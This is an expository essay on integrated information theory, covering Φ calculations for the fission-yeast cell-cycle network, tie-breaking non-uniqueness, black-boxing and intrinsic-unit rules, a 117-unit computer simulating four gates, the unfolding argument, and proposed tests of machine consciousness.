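The backbone's Φ can be shown to be zero without an elaborate calculation. Rum1 and Wee1 have no outputs in the backbone, so it is not strongly connected, and any network that is not strongly connected has Φ = 0.

It is less clear whether the two networks have the same function. Marshall and colleagues define function as reproducing the nine-state sequence. But the connections missing from the backbone make the full network robust, and a cell surely needs its control network to recover from disturbances. If function includes what happens from all 512 states, the two networks must differ in function, because they differ in Φ, and two networks of the same elements with identical transition tables have identical Φ.

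Like the two copying pairs, the two yeast networks show that a single sequence of states doesn't determine Φ, and in yeast that sequence matters biologically. The comparison doesn't settle whether integration contributes to robustness or simply comes with the extra connections. That would require comparing many networks that vary in both integration and number of connections.

### The knockout prediction

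Marshall and colleagues' one prediction about real cells is that knocking out the three genes of the trio together should have an effect "greater than the sum of its parts". They did not test it, and earlier results show that a test would be awkward. *Boolean Network Model Predicts Knockout Mutant Phenotypes of Fission Yeast* (Davidich and Bornholdt, 2013) reports that real cells survive without Ste9 or without Rum1. But Cdc2/13 is a complex of two proteins with separate genes, and losing either gene is lethal. Since that loss alone kills the cell, a test of the triple knockout would have to measure something finer than survival, such as the stage at which division stops.

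Even a clear result might be only weak evidence about IIT. Biologists already knew that losing certain genes together can have a more than additive effect. For example, cells can survive without Wee1 or without Rum1, but without both they divide too early and become smaller with each division until they die. The trio would support the causal analysis only if its combined effect were larger than that of comparable sets of genes that do not form a mechanism.

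### Ties in the calculation

Sara Walker, a co-author of the yeast paper, later found a problem with the trio's Φ. Hanson and Walker (2023) explain in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* that version 3.0 gives each mechanism the purview with the highest φ but has no agreed rule for ties. Tied purviews have different probability distributions, and Φ depends on those distributions. In a pair of one AND gate and one OR gate, both OFF, the loss of one mechanism can count as 5/36 or 5/72, depending on the purview chosen. PyPhi takes the largest of the tied purviews and, if several are equally large, the first of those it finds.

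Hanson and Walker wrote a program that follows up every tie. For the yeast trio it produced 244 possible values of Φ, from 0.00 to 0.83, of which the published 0.09 is one. If the value is zero, the trio isn't a system and has no border. (The starting state in their appendix has four proteins ON, so it can't be the resting state, but they recover the published value, which suggests a misprint.)

The trio keeps a single positive value if one always chooses the largest purview, as Oizumi and colleagues had proposed. Hanson and Walker object that this rule doesn't follow from the theory's postulates and fails to settle ties in some other networks. They could not check the six- and eight-protein sets, which are too large for their method. Ties don't affect the count of 49 mechanisms, because tied purviews have equal φ, but they could affect the count of 42 that constrain control proteins, because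 a tie can change which proteins a mechanism constrains.

### Other ways to find a border

Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), in *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit*, accept that finding a border requires interventions, but they change the measure. Version 3.0 sets elements outside a mechanism at random and holds elements outside the whole system fixed. Aguilera and Di Paolo instead let everything outside the set under study run normally, because they found that random settings distort the behaviour of very large systems. They also consider only effects, follow them over many time steps, and calculate φ but not Φ.

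Their simplest model has an "agent" region, whose elements influence one another with strength $J_r$, and an "environment" region, whose elements do not. Each region influences the other with strength $J_c$. Both regions are infinitely large, which makes the model solvable. Near the critical point, where collective activity sets in, their formulas imply

$$\frac{\varphi_{\text{agent}}}{\varphi_{\text{agent+environment}}}=\frac{J_r}{J_c^2}$$

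The critical point lies at $J_r+J_c^2=2$. At that point, when $J_c=0.8$, the ratio is about 2.1 and the agent alone is the most integrated unit. When $J_c=1.2$, the ratio is about 0.4 and the agent and environment together are the most integrated unit. A second model, with separate sensor and motor regions and an environment that has its own activity, behaves similarly, though the agent alone is the most integrated unit over a slightly wider range.

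These results show why the treatment of the outside matters, though they concern a different measure and so don't refute the yeast analysis. An agent often affects itself through its surroundings, and an analysis that freezes the surroundings misses that loop. The yeast model may be an example. In a real cell, size triggers the start of division, and division changes the cell's size. Marshall and colleagues treat each new start as an external event, so this loop can't appear in their result.

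Φ is also only one candidate measure of autonomy. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared it with many others in simulated agents that had evolved to follow a path marked with turn symbols. The symbols had fixed meanings in one task and changed meaning from trial to trial in the other two, where remembering the meanings helped. She ran evolution 50 times for each task and analysed the 97 agents that completed every path: 50 from the fixed task, 31 from the task with two changing symbols and 16 from the one with four. Each agent had at most four internal elements.

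One measure uses recorded activity to estimate how much of an agent's state its last four sensor inputs do not explain. It was about 0 bits in the fixed task and 1 bit in the other two, and it varied little among agents doing the same task. The extra bit probably reflects the memory of what the symbols mean. A version based on interventions varied much more among agents doing the same task. Φ also varied, and it was zero for every agent without loops between its internal elements. In each of the three tasks, some successful agents had no such loops.

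This is better evidence than the backbone that success at a task doesn't require integration, because the networks evolved and nobody had removed connections from them. Still, the agents that completed the paths did so in different ways. Different measures also classed different agents as autonomous. One agent had Φ = 0 even though its internal elements contributed strongly to its movements. Albantakis distinguishes agency, self-determination and closure from the environment, and associates Φ mainly with closure. On that reading, the yeast result is about one aspect of autonomy. Neither study addresses whether a system builds and repairs itself, since the wiring is fixed in both.

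### The yeast model under the revised definition

The group's latest change to its measure removes the borders in the yeast model, at least at the scale of single proteins. Because the yeast rule is deterministic, the revised φs is zero for all eight proteins together. It is also zero for every smaller set, because the proteins outside the set are held fixed when its effects are evaluated. The full network and the backbone would then both score zero, so the measure would no longer distinguish them. This is an inference from the definitions, not a published recalculation.

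Grouping proteins into larger units might make a border reappear. Marshall and colleagues grouped this network's proteins that way in the black-boxing paper, using the older Φ. Adding noise, which real proteins have, might also restore a border. If each of the eight proteins independently followed its rule 99% of the time, the next state that the system specifies would have a probability of about 0.92, and the upper limit on φs would rise from zero to about 0.12. But Davidich and Bornholdt deliberately built their model without such parameters, so anyone recalculating φs would first have to decide how noisy the proteins are.

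## Choosing the scale of analysis, and the step to digital computers

Every value of Φ for the yeast model depends on treating each protein as one element. Starting from single molecules, or grouping several proteins into one control unit, would give a different transition table and therefore a different Φ. Scientists usually pick whatever scale is convenient, but convenience can't settle the choice under IIT, which holds that a system has causal power whether or not anyone describes it. The choice also determines what the theory implies about computers, which one can describe as transistors, logic gates or registers.

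IIT analyzes a system at the scale where the measure is highest. In the black-boxing paper, Marshall and colleagues set out to show that Φ is not always highest at the finest scale, although many people would expect it to be because the small parts produce all of the system's behavior.

### Rules for a black box

Erik Hoel, Marshall and others had earlier grouped elements by averaging their states. Averaging suits collections of similar parts but makes little sense for a neuron, whose synapses, cell body and axon have different functions. A black box instead takes its state from a single output element at the end of the box's time step, which may span several time steps of the elements inside it.

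Everything else in the box is hidden. The analysis sets the hidden elements at random, lets them run undisturbed until the output appears, and replaces any other connection leaving the box with noise. Every element inside must contribute to the output, and no element can belong to two boxes. If boxes could overlap, one could describe any open physical system as carrying out any computation, as the philosopher David Chalmers had argued.

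The paper's first example has three XOR gates, each of which sends its state to the other two. Each signal passes through a COPY element, which delays it by one step. All nine elements, three XORs and six COPYs, are OFF.

At this scale only the three XOR gates form mechanisms, each with φ = 0.5. A single COPY does not, because being OFF shows that the gate before it was OFF but doesn't constrain the gate after it, whose state still depends on the other input. Two COPYs that feed the same gate together fix its next state, but each already fixes its own past separately, so the pair has no joint cause. The least damaging cut severs one gate from one of its two COPYs. The gate keeps its φ but now constrains one COPY instead of two, which shifts its effect distribution by 0.5, so Φ = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

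Now put each XOR gate in a box with the two COPYs that feed it, and use a time step of two. Each box outputs the XOR of the other two boxes. A single box has no effect, for the same reason that a single COPY had none. But if boxes A and B are both OFF, all three boxes must have been in the same state one step earlier, and C will be OFF next. Each of the three pairs is therefore a mechanism, again with φ = 0.5. Its distributions lie 0.75 from the unconstrained one for the past and 0.5 for the future. Any cut destroys all three pairs, so

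$$\Phi = 3 \times 0.5 \times (0.75+0.5)=1.875$$

| | Nine small elements | Three black boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | 3 single gates | 3 pairs of boxes |
| φ of each mechanism | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| States the network can enter (D1) | 64 | 4 |
| Φ | 0.25 | 1.875 |

Both scales have the same number of mechanisms, with the same φ values, but the boxes' mechanisms share elements, so every cut affects all of them. D1 falls sharply while Φ rises, so one can't use state variety to compare different scales of the same network.

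The figure of 0.25 depends on how one resolves a tie. Each gate's effect has the same φ whether the purview is one COPY or both. If the purview included only one COPY, cutting off the other would make no difference and Φ would be zero. The boxes would still have the higher Φ.

A second example has 55 NOR gates in five groups of 11. Φ is 0.453 for single gates, 0.080 when the gates form 20 AND and OR boxes, and 2.333 when each group of 11 forms one box that computes a majority vote. All three scales are local maxima, and every other grouping the team tried had Φ = 0.

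### Larger units in the yeast model

There are 4,140 ways to sort the eight yeast proteins into boxes, and on average about ten ways to choose the output elements for each arrangement. With time steps of two, three or four updates, this gives 124,176 larger-scale systems. Marshall and colleagues calculated Φ for all of them in each of the eight defined states of the division sequence. On average only 278 per state, about 0.22%, had Φ above zero.

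To find local maxima among these, the team defined two systems as neighbours if one can be turned into the other by adding or removing a protein, moving a protein to another box, or changing the time step by one update. By this definition there are 33 distinct local maxima, most of which last for only two or three of the eight states. Five persist through the whole sequence. One of these is the original set of eight single proteins, and the other four group the proteins into two or three boxes.

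The protein Slp1 is an output in all four of these groupings, though it did not stand out at the scale of single proteins. Marshall and colleagues suggest that Slp1 helps to hold the network together over longer times. This is plausible because Slp1 turns ON in the division sequence just before Cdc2/13 turns OFF and PP turns ON. But four groupings are not much evidence. With two or three outputs among eight proteins, chance alone would make any given protein an output in a quarter to three eighths of such groupings, and the team picked out Slp1 after seeing the results.

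### When a group counts as one unit

The 2018 rules tested whether the whole system was integrated, but did not test each box separately. To stop people from building boxes out of unrelated parts, the method cut between the small elements, often straight through a box. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues reject this approach in *Intrinsic units* (2026), the journal version of a 2024 preprint. They argue that if a system really consists of larger units, the cuts should fall between those units.

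Under their new rule, a group can serve as a unit only if its own φs, the version 4.0 measure, is above zero and higher than the φs of any valid system one could build from its parts. They call this "maximally irreducible within". A larger set containing the group may have a higher φs, and normally will, because the group is meant to be a component of a larger system.

A network of four noisy elements arranged in a square illustrates the rule. Each element strongly influences its horizontal neighbour and has φs = 0.024 by itself. With no vertical connections, a vertical pair has φs = 0 and can't be a unit. With a very weak vertical connection, the pair's φs rises to 0.005, but it still can't be a unit because each member has a higher φs alone. The pair is a valid unit only when the vertical connection is strong.

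The rule is comparative and sets no minimum φs. In the paper's smallest example, a pair with the same low φs of 0.005 qualifies because each member alone has a φs of zero. Marshall and colleagues then treat this pair as one unit that is ON only when both members are ON, and its φs rises to 0.788. That calculation leaves out the differentiation requirement in the group's latest definition of φs. The unit is OFF and stays OFF with a probability of about 0.997, so with that requirement its φs could not exceed about 0.004. Another way of defining the unit's state might give a higher φs, but finding it would mean repeating the search.

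The paper also has a new black-boxing example, with eight noisy elements in two mirror-image halves. The best set of single elements has φs = 0.135. Each half has only 0.030, but this is more than any set inside it, so both halves qualify. Treated as two units over two updates, they reach 1.118. The paper presents this as a lower bound, because nobody could try every alternative. A unit must have exactly two states, and the number of ways to assign them to the histories of $n$ elements over $\tau$ updates is

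$$2^{2^{\tau n}}-2$$

This is 14 for two elements and one update, and about $10^{77}$ for four elements and two updates, as in each half of the example.

No one has applied this test to the yeast groupings. If the test uses the latest φs, which is zero for deterministic elements, the groupings would all fail, and the lost border could not reappear at a larger scale. Grouping could supply the alternatives that Mayner, Marshall and Tononi require, but only where the small elements already behave somewhat randomly. This conclusion follows from combining the two definitions and appears in neither paper.

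### A computer that simulates four gates

In *Consciousness* (2014), IIT's proponents had argued that a simulated brain is no more conscious than a simulated star is heavy.

The machine that runs the simulation is real, however, so IIT had to account for the machine's own causal power. *Consciousness* offered only a suspicion that the machine would break down into many small systems, because each digital gate has few inputs and outputs.

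Ten years later, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) presented a worked example in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*. They designed a small stored-program computer and compared it with the network it simulates, the target. The target has four logic gates, P, Q, R and S. The computer has 117 units, including four registers that hold the simulated states of the gates. Its program contains the target's transition table. At each simulated step, a multiplexer, a circuit that selects among inputs, looks up the next state, and a clock releases it to the registers. The computer needs eight updates to simulate one step of the target.

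The four gates form a single system with a high Φ for its size, as version 4.0 defines Φ. The computer as a whole has φs = 0 and breaks down into 24 small systems, each with a Φ of 6 or less. By the theory's standard, each of these systems has a minimal experience, like the photodiode, but none of these experiences is related to the program. When the team loaded a different target, a four-unit network that follows the cellular automaton Rule 110, the target's causal structure changed substantially, while the computer's stayed simple and repetitive.

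The rules for units don't allow the 117-gate computer to be described at a larger scale as four units, one for each register, with a time step of eight updates. That description would have the same transition table as the target and the same φs. But all four registers depend on the same program, multiplexer and clock, and a shared part may neither belong to two units nor carry signals for two. Giving the shared parts to one register doesn't help, because the other three then lose their connections. A large unit would also need a higher φs than the small loops inside it.

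In their 2025 prize essay, *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues give two reasons of this kind: the computer's valid units don't line up with the function it performs, and its bottlenecks prevent a large integrated system. They have to argue from the computer's structure because no program could try every grouping of its 117 gates. The design can be extended to simulate any target, and they argue, again from structure, that the bottlenecks remain however large it grows. This argument is convincing for machines built on the same plan, but it doesn't include a calculation for a modern processor.

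Determinism is a problem here too, because the target's gates follow fixed rules. Under the latest definition, the target would have φs = 0, like the computer, and the contrast between them would vanish. The essay includes differentiation in its account of φs but still reports the target's high Φ from the earlier calculation.

### How equivalent the two systems are

The computer matches its target from every starting state, so it performs the whole function, whereas the yeast backbone is only known to match the full network along one sequence. But the computer's match is looser in another respect. The two yeast networks have the same proteins and the same time step, while the computer has 113 units with no counterpart in the target and takes eight updates for each of the target's steps. This is why its Φ can differ from the target's even though its four registers behave identically.

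Albantakis and colleagues give an intermediate example of three small networks that count coins in the same way and pass through equivalent sequences of internal states, but encode those states differently. The networks have different causal structures, and the third, in which unit A influences B and C but receives no input from them, has φs = 0.

Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could reproduce human behaviour, perhaps even by simulating the brain's neurons, without reproducing human experience. In the revised version of *Only what exists can cause* (2022), IIT's proponents go further, arguing that the computer as a whole doesn't exist as a single thing and therefore can't cause anything. Both conclusions assume IIT. The circuits show what the theory implies about computers, so someone who believes that the right computation is enough for consciousness can accept the calculations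 and still reject the theory.

Functionalists can also be stricter about what counts as the right computation. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defines equivalence by a system's internal organisation and its response to interventions, which excludes lookup tables. A stored-program computer "may or may not" qualify, depending on how its hardware and software are organised. So one can deny that matching behaviour guarantees matching experience without accepting Φ as the measure of experience.

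### Whether any experiment could show that Φ matters

If the four gates and the computer always give the same outputs, no test of their behaviour can show that one has an experience the other lacks. In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues developed this into a general objection to IIT, called the unfolding argument. If a network with loops runs for ten steps, one can build a chain of ten copies of it, each passing its results only to the next. Over those ten steps the chain responds to every input exactly as the original does, but it has no loops and its Φ is zero. Scientists learn about experience from what people say and do, and here that evidence is identical. If they trust the reports, they must conclude that the chain is as conscious as the original and that IIT is wrong, but if they distrust the chain's reports because its Φ is zero, they are assuming the theory they wanted to test.

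Hanson and Walker (2019) make the same point in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, using more closely matched networks. With a method from automata theory, they construct networks without feedback whose internal states correspond one to one with those of the original, so the two differ only in how they encode their states. The yeast paper treated a difference in Φ between two networks with the same sequence as a finding about autonomy, but the same kind of difference has no observable consequence when it is taken as a claim about experience.

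Marshall accepts the premise about behaviour. He told Brock University that he could program a computer to answer "Yes, I am conscious", so its answer would not show whether it is. The essay proposes testing the theory on healthy adults, whose consciousness is certain, and extending it to machines by inference once there is enough confidence in it. In a talk of the same title, Marshall also lists further validation in healthy adults first among the next steps.

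There is some evidence from humans. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but isn't needed for consciousness, which IIT explains by the cerebellum's separate, mostly one-way circuits. The perturbational complexity index measures how integrated and varied the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is, and it reliably separates conscious from unconscious people across sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury. The index doesn't calculate φs, though, and the essay acknowledges that many newer theories are also claimed to explain the balance of integration and variety.

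This reply answers the charge that IIT can't be tested at all. If φs turned out to be highest in a part of the brain that people can lose without any change in experience, that would be strong evidence against the theory. But in a human brain, causal structure and function change together. An injury that lowers integration also changes what the brain can do, so a functionalist can usually explain the same result. To say anything about consciousness in computers, we have to know whether causal structure or function matters when one changes without the other.

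IIT makes one prediction that seems to separate them. Neurons that are silent but able to fire should contribute to experience, and neurons prevented from firing should not. If an experimenter disables neurons that would have stayed silent anyway, the experience may change, according to IIT. But activity in the rest of the brain stays the same, including the activity that produces the person's report, so the person would report no change. The objection therefore still applies in the case where IIT differs most clearly from theories based on activity.

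### The plan for machines

The essay proposes calculating φs for machines from their hardware. A designer knows a chip's update rules, so its transition table is far easier to get than a brain's. The hard part is searching over states, cuts and groupings. Bottlenecks made this manageable for the 117-unit computer, but neuromorphic chips, which imitate the parallel wiring of nervous systems, lack them. Marshall and colleagues want to estimate φs by sampling, with confidence intervals and a formal test of whether it is zero, and to check the estimates against exact calculations on small networks.

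They would then have a model of a neuromorphic computer simulate a small target and compare the two causal structures, ignoring how the units are labelled. The computer might have little causal structure, a rich structure unrelated to the target's, or one that resembles it. They also plan to add controlled randomness to both systems, which would deal with the problem of determinism, and to study quantum computers later. Even a close resemblance would show only that, if IIT is right, the machine is conscious.

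The essay cites two of the three early papers, omitting the one on yeast, and its plan for machines does not depend on the borders found in that paper. It cites the state differentiation paper to support the idea that a system needs both variety and integration, but does not use the paper's theorem or correlations. It cites the black-boxing paper for the idea of treating gates and registers as larger units, but uses the newer rules to decide which units are valid. It also cites the 2019 comparison of approximations, in which Marshall took part, as an exception to the general lack of checks on heuristic measures.
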